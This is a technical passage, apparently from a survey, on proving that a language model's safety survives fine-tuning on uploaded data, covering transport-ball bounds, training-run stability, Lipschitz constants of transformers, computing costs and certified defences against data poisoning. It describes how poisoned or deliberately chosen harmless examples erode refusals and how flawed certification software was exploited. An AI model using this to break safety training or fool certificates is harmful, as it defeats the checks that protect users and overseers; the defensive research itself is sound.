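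Even when the theorem applies, β/γ can be large. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants by logistic regression on 10 features. They added a penalty on large parameters to make the loss strongly convex. With this penalty, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the ratio was at least 37. In a variant that took one gradient step per round of retraining, the model still converged when its predictions affected the data only weakly, although none of the settings they tried met the theorem's condition. The bound can therefore be pessimistic even for a simple model.

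### A worked certificate

Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the unsafe rate as a function of the parameters. (This again assumes an unsafe rate that varies smoothly.) Combining the two limits gives

H(A(P)) ≤ H(A(P0)) + L(β/γ)ρ.

As an invented example, suppose that the unsafe rate after training on the reference data is 1%, the tolerance is 5%, L = 2, β = 1 and γ = 0.1. The retention claim then holds for every radius up to

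ρ = (0.05 − 0.01) × 0.1 / (2 × 1) = 0.002.

In a file of 10,000 examples, a radius of 0.002 allows 20 examples to move by a distance of 1, or one example to move by 20. A file with 50 poisoned examples, each at distance 1, is 0.005 from the reference and so lies outside the ball. But if ordinary uploads are typically 0.3 from the reference, as in the earlier example, they lie outside it too, at 150 times the radius.

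Making the reference model safer would help little, since even an unsafe rate of zero would raise the radius only to 0.0025. Doubling γ would double the radius. Rescaling the ground metric has no real effect, because measuring distances in units a tenth as large multiplies the radius by 10 and divides β by 10. Using the largest gradient difference over all parameters as the ground metric makes β equal to 1 by definition, but the provider then has to compute that metric.

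The bound also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. With a strongly convex loss, a run that stops where the gradient has length g is at most g/γ from the minimum. If both runs in the example stop at a gradient of length 0.001, each may be 0.01 from its minimum. This can increase the difference between their unsafe rates by as much as 2 × 2 × 0.01, or 4 percentage points, which is the whole margin. Comparing the runs step by step avoids this addition and doesn't require a convex loss.

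### Comparing two training runs step by step

The loss of a neural network has ridges and many minima, so no positive γ exists. Fine-tuning also usually stops well before reaching a minimum. But both runs start from the same parameters and use the same training procedure. Suppose each takes T steps of gradient descent on its whole dataset, with step size η. We now call the earlier constant β β_z, and use β_θ for the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the parameters, which limits how sharply the loss can curve.

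Let d_t be the distance between the runs after t steps. At the next step, the gap can widen because the runs evaluate the gradient at different parameters, which adds at most ηβ_θ d_t, and because they average it over different datasets, which adds at most ηβ_z ρ. Therefore

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηβ_θ) d_t + ηβ_z ρ.

The runs start together, so d_0 = 0, and adding up the contributions of all the steps gives

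d_T ≤ ρ (β_z/β_θ) ((1 + ηβ_θ)^T − 1).

Each step magnifies the gap left by earlier steps, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. The table gives the bracketed term for ηβ_θ = 0.01, and the certified radius for the invented example with β_z = β_θ = 1 and no convexity.

| Steps T | Bracket | Certified radius | Examples in 10,000 that may move by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 | all |
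| 25 | 0.28 | 0.071 | 708 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 0.012 | 117 |
| 500 | 144 | 0.00014 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.00000095 | none |

After 1,000 steps, the certificate would allow a single example to move by less than 0.01. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning took 25 steps on 100 examples and 1,250 steps on 5,000. At the invented value of ηβ_θ, the bracketed term would be 0.28 for the shorter run and about 250,000 for the longer one.

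This growth is possible in principle. If the loss is an upside-down parabola in θ plus a term β_z zθ for each example, two runs that start together at the top separate at exactly this rate. If the loss is convex everywhere and the steps are small enough, a training step never magnifies an existing gap between the runs, and the bound becomes ηTβ_z ρ. For 1,000 steps of size 0.01, that is 10ρ instead of 21,000ρ.

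A real loss curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others, so assuming the worst curvature at every step probably makes the bound much too high. A provider could tighten the bound by tracking the range of parameters that a run can reach. The provider would also need valid values of β_θ and β_z for a transformer, which are hard to compute.

Real training also differs from this calculation in that it usually computes each gradient from a few randomly chosen examples. *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) compares the distributions of parameters that such training can produce. For some non-convex losses, it proves bounds that do not grow with the number of steps. But without added noise, the non-convex bound includes a term that never vanishes and that increases as the loss gets further from strong convexity. This term could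 use up a certificate's tolerance even at a radius near zero. A bound on distributions also supports a claim about the average unsafe rate over random seeds, not about the rate for the one seed the provider uses.

The bound above covers plain gradient descent. Adam's first step changes each parameter by −ηg/(|g| + ε), where g is that parameter's gradient and ε is typically 10^−8. A gradient of 0.000001 therefore produces almost a full step in one direction, and a gradient of −0.000001 almost a full step in the other. Near zero, Adam's step is 10^8 times as sensitive to the gradient as a plain gradient step, so the same reasoning would give a far larger bound for Adam unless the provider also raised ε.

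### Penalising distance from the starting model

A provider can restore strong convexity by adding a penalty to the training loss:

F_P(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²,

where θ0 is the starting model. This is a proximal penalty. If the gradient of F_P is β_θ-Lipschitz, the loss can curve downwards by at most β_θ in any direction. The penalty adds μ to the curvature everywhere, so if μ is greater than β_θ, the total is strongly convex with γ = μ − β_θ, and

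‖θ(P) − θ(P0)‖ ≤ β_z ρ / (μ − β_θ).

If the steps are small enough, the same bound holds when training stops early, after any number of steps. With β_θ = β_z = 1, a penalty of μ = 1.1 gives γ = 0.1 and the same certified radius of 0.002 as before. Raising μ to 3 would increase the radius to 0.04.

The penalty also holds back learning. Consider a direction in which the task loss is a parabola with curvature h and its minimum is a distance D from the starting model. With the penalty, training moves the model only

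D · h/(h + μ).

Since h is at most β_θ and μ must exceed β_θ, the model always covers less than half the distance. With μ = 1.1 and h = 1, it covers 48% of the distance and removes 73% of the loss it could have removed in that direction. At the same μ, it removes 16% when h = 0.1 and less than 2% when h = 0.01.

Much of what a model needs to learn may lie in directions with low curvature. Guo and colleagues measured curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients to measure how sharply the probability of the right answer changes in each direction. They computed it separately for each block of weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 science questions. The sharpest direction in each block accounted for 27% of the total curvature across the block's 64 sharpest directions, and the top five accounted for 52%. The other 59 shared the remaining 48%, so a penalty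 large enough to control the sharpest directions would greatly reduce learning in most of the others.

A weaker penalty is a compromise. Setting μ = 0.5 lowers the growth factor per step from 1.01 to 1.005, and the multiplier on ρ after 1,000 steps from 21,000 to about 290. That is still too large for a useful certificate in the invented example, but the weaker penalty could help over a few hundred steps.

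Another option is to favour parameters around which the loss is flatter during training, which Guo and colleagues tried using adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). In the Llama model with about 10,000 safety examples, the unsafe rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was 42.1% with ASAM and 59.6% with ordinary full fine-tuning. After 5,000 harmless examples, the rates were 49.4% and 67.6%. For the corresponding Qwen model, they were 24.5% and 67.5% after 100 examples, and 34.2% and 57.6% after 5,000. The batch sizes differed, so the comparison is not exact. ASAM clearly reduced the unsafe rates, but they remained far above a tolerance of 5%, and the method gives no proved limit on the curvature.

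### Approximating training by one small step

If training is short enough, the unsafe rate depends on the data almost linearly, and the dual formula for distributionally robust optimisation applies. After one step from θ0,

H(θ1) = H(θ0) + E_P[φ(z)] + R, where φ(z) = −η ∇H(θ0) · ∇ℓ(θ0; z).

Here φ(z) is positive if training on z moves the parameters in a direction that raises the unsafe rate. The average of φ under P is linear in P, as the dual formula requires.

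The remainder R is what makes this an approximation. Suppose that no training gradient is longer than G, and that the gradient of H is κ-Lipschitz in the parameters. Then

|R| ≤ ½ κη²G².

Doubling the step size doubles the linear term but multiplies the limit on the remainder by four.

For T steps with a total length of s = ηT, we can use the same φ with s in place of η. The training gradient now also changes along the way, and the limit becomes

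|R| ≤ ½ s²G(κG + Lβ_θ).

With G = 5, κ = 10, L = 2 and β_θ = 1, a total length of 0.01 gives a remainder of at most 1.3 percentage points, which a provider could subtract from a margin of 4 points. A length of 0.1 raises that bound to 130 points, which is useless because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The 1,000-step run in the table above has a length of 10.

The linear term is least informative when the starting model is very safe. The unsafe rate cannot fall below zero, so if H(θ0) = 0 and H is smooth, its gradient at θ0 must be zero. Then φ(z) = 0 for every example, including instructions for making a bomb. The linear worst case would be zero at any radius, and all of the risk would be in the remainder.

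Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show how the effect shrinks as a model approaches this point. They study the expected share of aligned answers, which for a safety test is 1 − H. To first order, its change after a training step is an average over the training examples, so it is linear in P. For each token the model might write in answer to a test prompt, the formula contains a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability, given the text so far, that the answer will turn out to be aligned. This factor is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at p = 99%, so, all else equal, the same update changes safety about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. The first-order bound in the earlier example with "can" and "can't" failed for the same reason.

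Their formula assumes that training on one token affects the scores of other tokens in roughly stable proportions throughout fine-tuning. This is plausible for short runs, but they note that it is unclear whether the assumption holds at industrial scale.

Their experiments give another reason not to infer a model's sensitivity from its safety score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal template to many styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they were later fine-tuned on data from a cleaned version of Alpaca. In another test, they trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety score was close to its original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models given more safety training the first time relearned faster. A provider therefore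 has to measure ∇H for its own starting model.

### Why damage can start slowly and then accelerate

In February 2026, researchers published a geometric argument that further undermines first-order guarantees. They argued that even if the training gradient initially avoids every direction that matters for safety, training can later bend towards those directions, and the damage then grows with the fourth power of training time.

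They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model assigns to ideal safe answers, and assume that the starting model already gives each answer exactly its ideal probability. Safety is then at its maximum, where its gradient is zero, so a small change v in the parameters lowers it by about ½ vᵀFv. Here F is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. Their result requires three conditions:

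- F has only a few large eigenvalues, so the damage comes mainly from movement in a small number of sensitive directions.
- The training gradient g is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start.
- As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The vector (∇g)g describes this turning, and its part in those directions, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least a.

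With very small steps, training follows a smooth path, and after a time t (the total length of the steps) the parameters have moved by

θ(t) − θ0 = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

The t term is almost zero in the sensitive directions because g is nearly perpendicular to them. The t² term remains, so the drift in those directions grows as t². Damage is proportional to the square of the drift, so it grows as about a²t⁴/8.

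A toy model with two parameters illustrates this. Let x be a task parameter and s a sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the training loss be −x − xs. The gradient is initially −1 along x and zero along s, so a first-order check finds no risk. But as x increases, the gradient along s grows in magnitude. After a short time t, x is about t and s is about t²/2. If the safety loss is ½s², it is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1, 16 times as much (0.0002) at t = 0.2, and 0.147 at t = 1. If training ends at t = 1, a test one tenth of the way through would therefore detect less than a ten-thousandth of the final damage.

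However, the published proof does not establish the law in general, because it allows an error of order t³ in the estimate of the safety loss. For short training times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could hide or cancel the effect. The toy model does not have this error because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Any small overlap between g and the sensitive directions also causes a drift proportional to t. This drift is larger at first, so the fourth power would appear only once the drift from the bending had overtaken it.

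The assumption about the starting model is also strong. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 6.2% in Guo and colleagues' test, so some change to its parameters would presumably make it safer. For such a model, the gradient of safety is not zero, so fine-tuning can raise or lower safety in proportion to t from the first step. The researchers also offer a weaker assumption, but it still requires the starting model to be at a local maximum of safety.

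Their experiments support parts of the argument. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the condition on eigenvalues requires. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model score their answers to the AdvBench requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Full fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 1.11 to 1.38–1.77 on ordinary data, 3.65–3.82 on bad advice or harmless examples chosen to damage safety, and 4.51 on openly harmful data. They compared the harmfulness scores with an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the actual change in the weights. For full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated dangerous datasets from ordinary ones, but it did not single out the harmless examples chosen to damage safety. For LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

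The overlap score requires the weights after fine-tuning, so it cannot assess a dataset before training. The researchers did not measure how fast the gradient turns, because that would take too much computation, and they did not check whether damage grew as t⁴ during a run. The experiments show that safety depends on a few directions and that movement along them often does harm, but they don't test the fourth-power law.

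Guo and colleagues' measurements give mixed support to the geometry. In the released Llama model, the sharpest direction for refusals accounted for 49% of the total sharpness of the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for science questions. Additional safety training then reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one weight matrix of the last layer increased 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. So a provider that measured sharpness only in the starting model would underestimate it later in training. The initial flatness may also partly reflect the model's confidence rather than robustness, because the gradient for a refusal shrinks as its probability approaches 100%.

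### Which first-order guarantees still hold

Because the training path bends, guarantees based only on gradients at the start are unreliable. These include filters that remove examples whose initial gradients conflict with safety, and the one-step worst case unless the provider also bounds the remainder. Guo and colleagues' finding that low-conflict data still broke safety is consistent with this. The step-by-step bound still holds because β_θ already accounts for changes in the gradient's direction at every step, which is one reason the bound is so large.

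The researchers apply the same criticism to methods that keep updates away from a fixed set of sensitive directions. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes one such method, GuardSpace, which constrains a LoRA-style correction to keep the model's internal activations on harmful prompts unchanged. In the paper's tests on three chat models, harmfulness scores stayed low even when up to 20% of the fine-tuning examples were unsafe.

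Here the criticism seems too broad. In the toy model, removing the part of the gradient along s at every step keeps s at zero throughout training, however the path bends. Similarly, if a correction to each layer doesn't change the activations that a given prompt produces, every later layer receives the same input as before, and the answer to that prompt stays exactly the same, even after a long run. The guarantee weakens if the constraint holds only approximately, or if the prompt is too different from those the developers used to set the constraint.

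A provider can also replace the one-step approximation with one that takes account of bending, by linearising around the whole reference run instead of the starting model. Let θ_0, …, θ_T be the parameters during training on P0. For a small shift in the data, the rise in the unsafe rate is approximately E_P[φ(z)] − E_P0[φ(z)], where

φ(z) = −η Σ_t q_{t+1} · ∇ℓ(θ_t; z), with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1.

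The vector q_t describes how a small change in the parameters at step t affects the final unsafe rate. We compute it backwards from q_T = ∇H(θ_T) using q_t = (I − η∇²F_P0(θ_t)) q_{t+1}. The second derivatives in this formula measure the curvature of F_P0 along the reference run.

This φ is still linear in P, so the dual formula still applies. The remainder now depends on the square of the distance between the two runs rather than the square of the training length. This is an improvement for small radii, but the only proved limit on that distance is the one that grows exponentially with T. The provider also has to store or recompute the parameters at every step. If the reference run ends with an unsafe rate of exactly zero, ∇H(θ_T) is zero, so φ again assigns no risk to any example.

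## Computing the worst case for a large language model

If a function φ approximates the effect of each training example on the unsafe rate, the worst case over the transport ball is the highest average of φ over any dataset in the ball. Researchers have computed such worst cases for small image classifiers. For a language model, the search for the worst training examples is too large to complete, and the constants that could replace the search are either unknown or enormous.

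### The dual formula

For a function f of a single example, the dual formula introduced earlier reads

sup over P with W(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[f(z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_{z0∼P0}[ sup over z of (f(z) − λ c(z, z0)) ] }.

λ is the penalty per unit of transport cost, and λρ is the penalty for using the whole budget ρ. A small λ makes the inner supremum over z large and a large λ makes λρ large, so the minimum lies in between.

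As an example, let f(z) = z² and c(z, z0) = (z − z0)², put all of P0 at the point 1, and set ρ = 0.01. (With a squared cost, ρ limits the average squared distance, without the root.) If λ is 1 or less, the inner supremum is infinite because z² outgrows the penalty. For larger λ, the best z is λ/(λ − 1), and the inner supremum happens to have the same value. We therefore minimise

0.01λ + λ/(λ − 1).

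The derivative, 0.01 − 1/(λ − 1)², is zero at λ = 11, which gives a worst case of 0.11 + 1.1 = 1.21. As a check, at λ = 11 the opponent moves the point from 1 to 1.1, which uses the whole budget of 0.1² = 0.01, and 1.1² is 1.21.

A provider doesn't have to find the best λ, because every λ gives a valid upper bound. In the example, λ = 5 gives 1.30 and λ = 21 gives 1.26. But the bound can fail if the inner supremum is underestimated. Suppose that at λ = 11 a search stops early, at z = 1.05. It gives an inner value of 1.075 instead of 1.1, for a total of 1.185. This is below the true worst case, so a certificate based on it would be false.

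### Smooth losses

Sinha and colleagues identified a class of problems in which the inner search is easy. Suppose the loss curves upwards in z by at most L_zz, and the cost curves upwards by at least 1. When λ exceeds L_zz, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. In the example above, z² has a curvature of 2 and the penalty has a curvature of 2λ, so the threshold was λ = 1. High values of λ correspond to small radii, so the method is accurate only for small shifts.

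Their certificate covers a ball around the source of the data, of which the training set is a sample. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the worst expected loss is at most

λρ + (average inner supremum over the n sampled examples) + ε_n(t).

The last term allows for sampling error. It grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of examples n, roughly as √(d/n) for d parameters. With 20 million LoRA parameters and 10,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 45, which is useless for bounding a share that cannot exceed 1. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. A provider whose reference distribution is one particular file can legitimately drop the term, because the dual formula holds exactly for that file.

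The original experiments were small. One used points in the plane and a network with hidden layers of four and two units. Another used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and a network with three convolutional layers. Even on MNIST, the penalised problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images at the chosen λ. The theory also excludes networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Finding the inner supremum for these networks is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

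A first-order approximation is faster to compute. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train image classifiers. For a W2 ball of radius δ, the approximation is the average loss plus δ times the root mean square size of the loss's gradient in z. In the example above, δ is 0.1 and the gradient is 2, so the approximation gives 1.20 instead of 1.21. The theorem behind it shows that the error shrinks faster than δ but gives no numerical bound on the error, so a provider cannot use the result as a certificate.

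### Searching over text

In fine-tuning, f is φ and each z is a prompt with an answer. If an example has 500 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are 10^2500 possible examples. Gradient ascent cannot move through them in small steps because tokens are discrete.

A common workaround is to search over embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first converts tokens, and let them vary freely. The search may then end at vectors that correspond to no token. Rounding each one to the nearest token gives real text, but φ may be much lower for that text. The exact supremum over this larger space would still be a valid upper bound, because the space contains every text, provided that the cost of moving between real texts stays the same.

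However, that bound can be too loose to use. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes this problem for a box that encloses all allowed edits, using the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate. Because any token can change at any position, the box has to cover the whole vocabulary at every position. It therefore contains every text of the same length, even if only one edit is allowed. Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only synonym substitutions.

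A local search over tokens or embeddings gives only a lower bound on the inner supremum, so it cannot certify safety. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to adversarial training, which protects a model only against the worst inputs a search finds. A local search can still refute a certificate. If the examples it finds form a dataset inside the ball, the provider can train on that dataset and measure the unsafe rate.

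Some ground metrics make it possible to skip the search. Under edit distance, two different texts are always at least 1 apart. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values of φ. At a price of λ = R, no move is worth its cost, so the inner supremum is φ(z0), and the dual formula gives

E_P[φ] ≤ E_P0[φ] + Rρ.

At λ = R/2, a move of two or more edits gains no more than its penalty, so the provider has to check only single edits. For one training step of size η, R is at most 2η‖∇H(θ0)‖G, where G bounds the length of the training gradients. This bound is easy to prove, but it treats every one-word change as a switch from the safest possible example to the most harmful, much as total variation does.

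The Lipschitz inequality gives a finer bound without a search, because the average of φ can rise by at most Lip(φ)·ρ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated Lipschitz constants for small convolutional networks that classify text, measuring distance in character edits. They bounded the constant of each layer and multiplied the bounds. If the correct class leads by a margin m and the constant is K, fewer than m/K edits cannot change the prediction. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, they verified correct predictions for 38.80% of articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. An earlier method that checks replacements directly can need tens of thousands of passes through the network for a single edit.

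For fine-tuning, the constant has to describe training gradients rather than predictions:

Lip(φ) ≤ η‖∇H(θ0)‖ · β_z.

Here β_z bounds how much the training gradient can change from one example to another. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, so β_z bounds a second derivative, taken once in the parameters and once in the example. Sinha and colleagues assume constants of this kind. To apply their concavity argument to φ itself, a provider would also have to bound a third derivative.

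### Lipschitz constants of transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on products of those vectors. Larger vectors therefore make the output more sensitive to changes in the input. For example, suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, R and −R as their vectors, and the weight on each token is proportional to the exponential of its number times the first token's number. The first token's output is 0, because R and −R cancel. If we change the first token to a small number δ, its output becomes about δ(2R² + 1)/3, which is 67δ for R = 10 and 6,667δ for R = 100.

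Since R can be as large as we like, attention has no global Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proposed computing the weights from distances between vectors instead of their dot products. This version has a constant, which according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) depends on the length of the text but not on the size of the vectors.

Ordinary models keep the vectors bounded by normalising them before attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proved that on bounded inputs, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most as √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, the paper measured growth of about n^(1/4). Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the worst case by 10 but the typical sensitivity by only about 3. A proof still has to allow for the higher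 rate, because the paper also constructed inputs on which the sensitivity grew as √n.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, restate the bound for one attention head as

√3 · ‖W_v‖ · √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where r is the largest length of an input vector, W_v is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors, and A is the matrix that determines the weights. If r and both matrix norms are 1, a text of 1,000 tokens gives a bound of about 122. Multiplying this over 32 layers gives about 10^67, even before we count the other parts of the model. One of these parts is the normalisation itself, which divides by the spread of a vector's entries and, as Brau and colleagues note, becomes infinitely sensitive as that spread approaches zero.

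Most of the looseness in the bound comes from multiplying the constants, which assumes that one input can be the worst case for every layer at once. Better analysis of individual parts will therefore not necessarily tighten it. For example, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. On attention scores from Qwen3-8B and GPT-2, the measured values reached 0.4995 and 0.4999, so that part of the bound is already tight.

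Bounds on sensitivity to the parameters can also be large. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds the effect of changing every parameter in an attention layer by up to a given amount, with a constant of 3HA³BN³. Here H is the number of heads, A and B limit the size of the entries in the inputs and weights respectively, and N is the width of the layer. For 32 heads, a width of 4,096 and A = B = 1, the constant is 6.6 trillion for one layer. Trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, which allows a smaller B, but the constant falls only in proportion to B.

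### Transformers with enforced bounds

A developer can also limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed normalisation, rescaled attention, and replaced the usual sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could enlarge its input. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the next token of internet text, and their largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

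| Limit on each matrix | Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10^264 matched the ordinary one only after training on four times as much text. A much smaller model, with 2 million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare with a bound below 2, so keeping the bound small may reduce accuracy less on easier tasks.

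The bound limits how far the model's output scores can move when the input embeddings move by one unit. Newhouse and colleagues measure each movement as the largest root mean square change at any token position. The bound of 10^264 is a product over many layers and probably far exceeds the model's real sensitivity. The model's internal values stayed small on real text, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case.

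The constant also depends on the scale of the output scores. Dividing them all by 10^264 would reduce the bound to 1 without changing which token the model ranks first, but it would also shrink that token's lead over the others by the same factor. A small constant is therefore useful only if the leads remain large.

A fine-tuning certificate needs constants for changes in the parameters and in the training gradients, which Newhouse and colleagues did not compute. Their constant is still relevant because a change in an early layer's weights affects the output through all the later layers. Any layer-by-layer bound on L, the sensitivity of the unsafe rate to the parameters, therefore includes those layers' input–output constants. If L were 10^264 and the other constants were 1, a margin of 4 percentage points would give a certified radius of 4 × 10^−266.

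Developers have since built larger models with small constants, but without ordinary attention. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a constant of 1. They used matrices that preserve the length of every vector, and replaced attention with a fixed operation that shifts some features to neighbouring positions. *LipSSM* (2026) describes a state-space model, another architecture for sequences, whose constant is at most 1 whatever its parameters. Brau and colleagues, reviewing the field in October 2026, knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A provider would also have to train a new language model from scratch, because these guarantees don't apply to existing models.

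### Estimated constants

Measuring a Lipschitz constant on a sample gives only a lower bound, because the constant is the largest ratio over all pairs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements, and notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a constant by sampling 100 sets of parameters around a starting model and 1,000 pairs of training examples. The estimates rose only gradually with distance from the starting model, which suggests that typical behaviour is fairly stable but does not rule out a larger constant in the worst case.

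The software can also introduce underestimates. A standard method for finding the norm of a matrix approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in a published certification program. The program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, although the researchers could find adversarial examples within the certified distance for most of those images. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, and language models are usually trained at low numerical precision.

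### Memory and computing time

The times below are rough estimates for a model with 7 billion parameters, examples of 500 tokens, and one processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Computing the gradient for one example takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2.1 × 10^13 in total, which is about 0.05 seconds. The estimates assume that each step of a local search takes three times as long.

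| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
| φ for 10,000 reference examples | 9 minutes |
| Local search with 15 steps for each of the 10,000 | 6 hours |
| Every one-token change to a single example | 30 days |
| Every one-token change to all 10,000 | 830 years |
| Every two-token change to a single example | 2 million years |

The calculations that finish within a day give either φ at the reference data or a lower bound on the worst case. Checking all one-token changes would take about a month on 10,000 processors, but this would be a proof only if the penalty λ ruled out all larger changes.

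Memory is a problem mainly if the ground metric compares training gradients. To compute φ, the provider needs only the slope of the loss in the direction of ∇H(θ0), and can discard each gradient after use. But to compute gradient distances, it has to compare the gradient of every reference example with that of every uploaded one. At 4 bytes per number, one full gradient takes 28 gigabytes, and the gradients for a file of 10,000 examples take 280 terabytes.

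LoRA reduces this to the 800 gigabytes calculated earlier for 20 million trainable parameters. It saves only about a third of the computing time, because the calculation still passes through the whole network. If the provider trains only the LoRA parameters, leaving out the others introduces no error. However, the one-step approximation misses the effect of training A, because B starts at zero in LoRA's product BA, which makes the initial gradient for A zero too. That effect is entirely in the remainder. The product also makes the curvature of the loss grow with the size of A and B, so the proof needs a limit on both.

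Random projection shrinks the gradients further by replacing each one with a smaller set of random combinations of its entries. For two files of 10,000 examples each, about 10,000 combinations per gradient are enough for a 99% probability that the projection understates none of the 100 million distances by more than about 5%. The gradients for both files then fit into 800 megabytes. The provider divides the measured distances by 0.95 to allow for the possible understatement.

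The proof then holds with 99% probability instead of certainty, and only if the customer chose the file without knowing the random combinations. A customer who knew them could look for examples whose gradients differ from the reference only in ways that the projection hides. The 10,000 combinations also preserve only the distances between the two files. But the inner supremum ranges over all possible texts, and covering all 10^2500 of them would take about 2.5 million combinations, an eighth the size of the LoRA gradient.

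### Training only the last layer

Freezing most of the layers saves memory and time, because the gradient calculation can stop at the lowest layer being trained. As with LoRA, the proof remains valid as long as the provider also freezes those layers during fine-tuning. If the provider trains them but ignores their gradients in the proof to save memory, the proof omits part of the change in the model.

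In the extreme case, the provider trains only the output matrix, which converts the model's final features into a score for each possible next token. The loss is convex in this matrix, so adding the proximal penalty with any positive μ makes it strongly convex. The earlier proof for strongly convex losses compares the two datasets only at θ(P0), the parameters after training on the reference data. We can therefore use the gradient distance at θ(P0) as the ground metric, and if training reaches the minimum,

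‖θ(P) − θ(P0)‖ ≤ W1(P, P0)/μ.

The provider can compute this bound for any uploaded file, without a search over text or a Lipschitz constant for attention.

The unsafe rate also has a provable constant L in this case. Suppose the final features have length 1, and the model samples answers of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 1. Changing the output matrix by a distance d changes each token's score by at most d, which shifts at most d/2 of the probability at each step. Over 512 steps, these shifts change the probability of any set of answers by at most 256d, so L is at most 256.

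This certificate is complete, but its radius is very small. For a margin of 4 percentage points and μ = 0.1, the radius is 0.04 × 0.1/256, or about 0.000016. In a file of 10,000 examples, moving one example by a distance of 1 shifts the data by 0.0001, about six times the certified radius. With μ = 10, the certificate would allow 15 such moves. But if the training loss is an average over tokens, its curvature is at most 1/2, because softmax has a constant of 1/2. By the earlier formula for the proximal penalty, training with μ = 10 would then cover less than 5% of the distance to the task's optimum in any direction.

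## Certificates from tracking or partitioning the training run

The bounds discussed so far rely on constants that must hold for every text and every model that training could reach, which is one reason they are loose. Two methods avoid such constants and still give proofs that cover changes to the training data. Abstract Gradient Training tracks the range of values each parameter could take during one training run. Deep Partition Aggregation trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so a changed example can affect only one or two votes. Abstract Gradient Training has so far worked only for small networks, but voting has produced certificates for language models.

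### Keeping an interval for every parameter

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, consider an attacker who can change up to n training examples, moving each by at most ε. For every parameter, they keep an interval [θ_L, θ_U] that contains all the values it could have reached by that point in training. The algorithm has four steps, and it repeats the last three for every batch:

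- Set both ends of each interval to the parameter's starting value, since the attacker cannot change the starting model.
- For each example in the batch, pass intervals instead of numbers forward and then backward through the network. This gives bounds on every entry of the gradient that hold for any parameters in the current intervals. Do this once with the example as it is and once allowing it to move by ε.
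- For each parameter, find an upper bound g_U on the average gradient by assuming that the attacker moves the n examples that could raise it most. Find a lower bound g_L in the same way.
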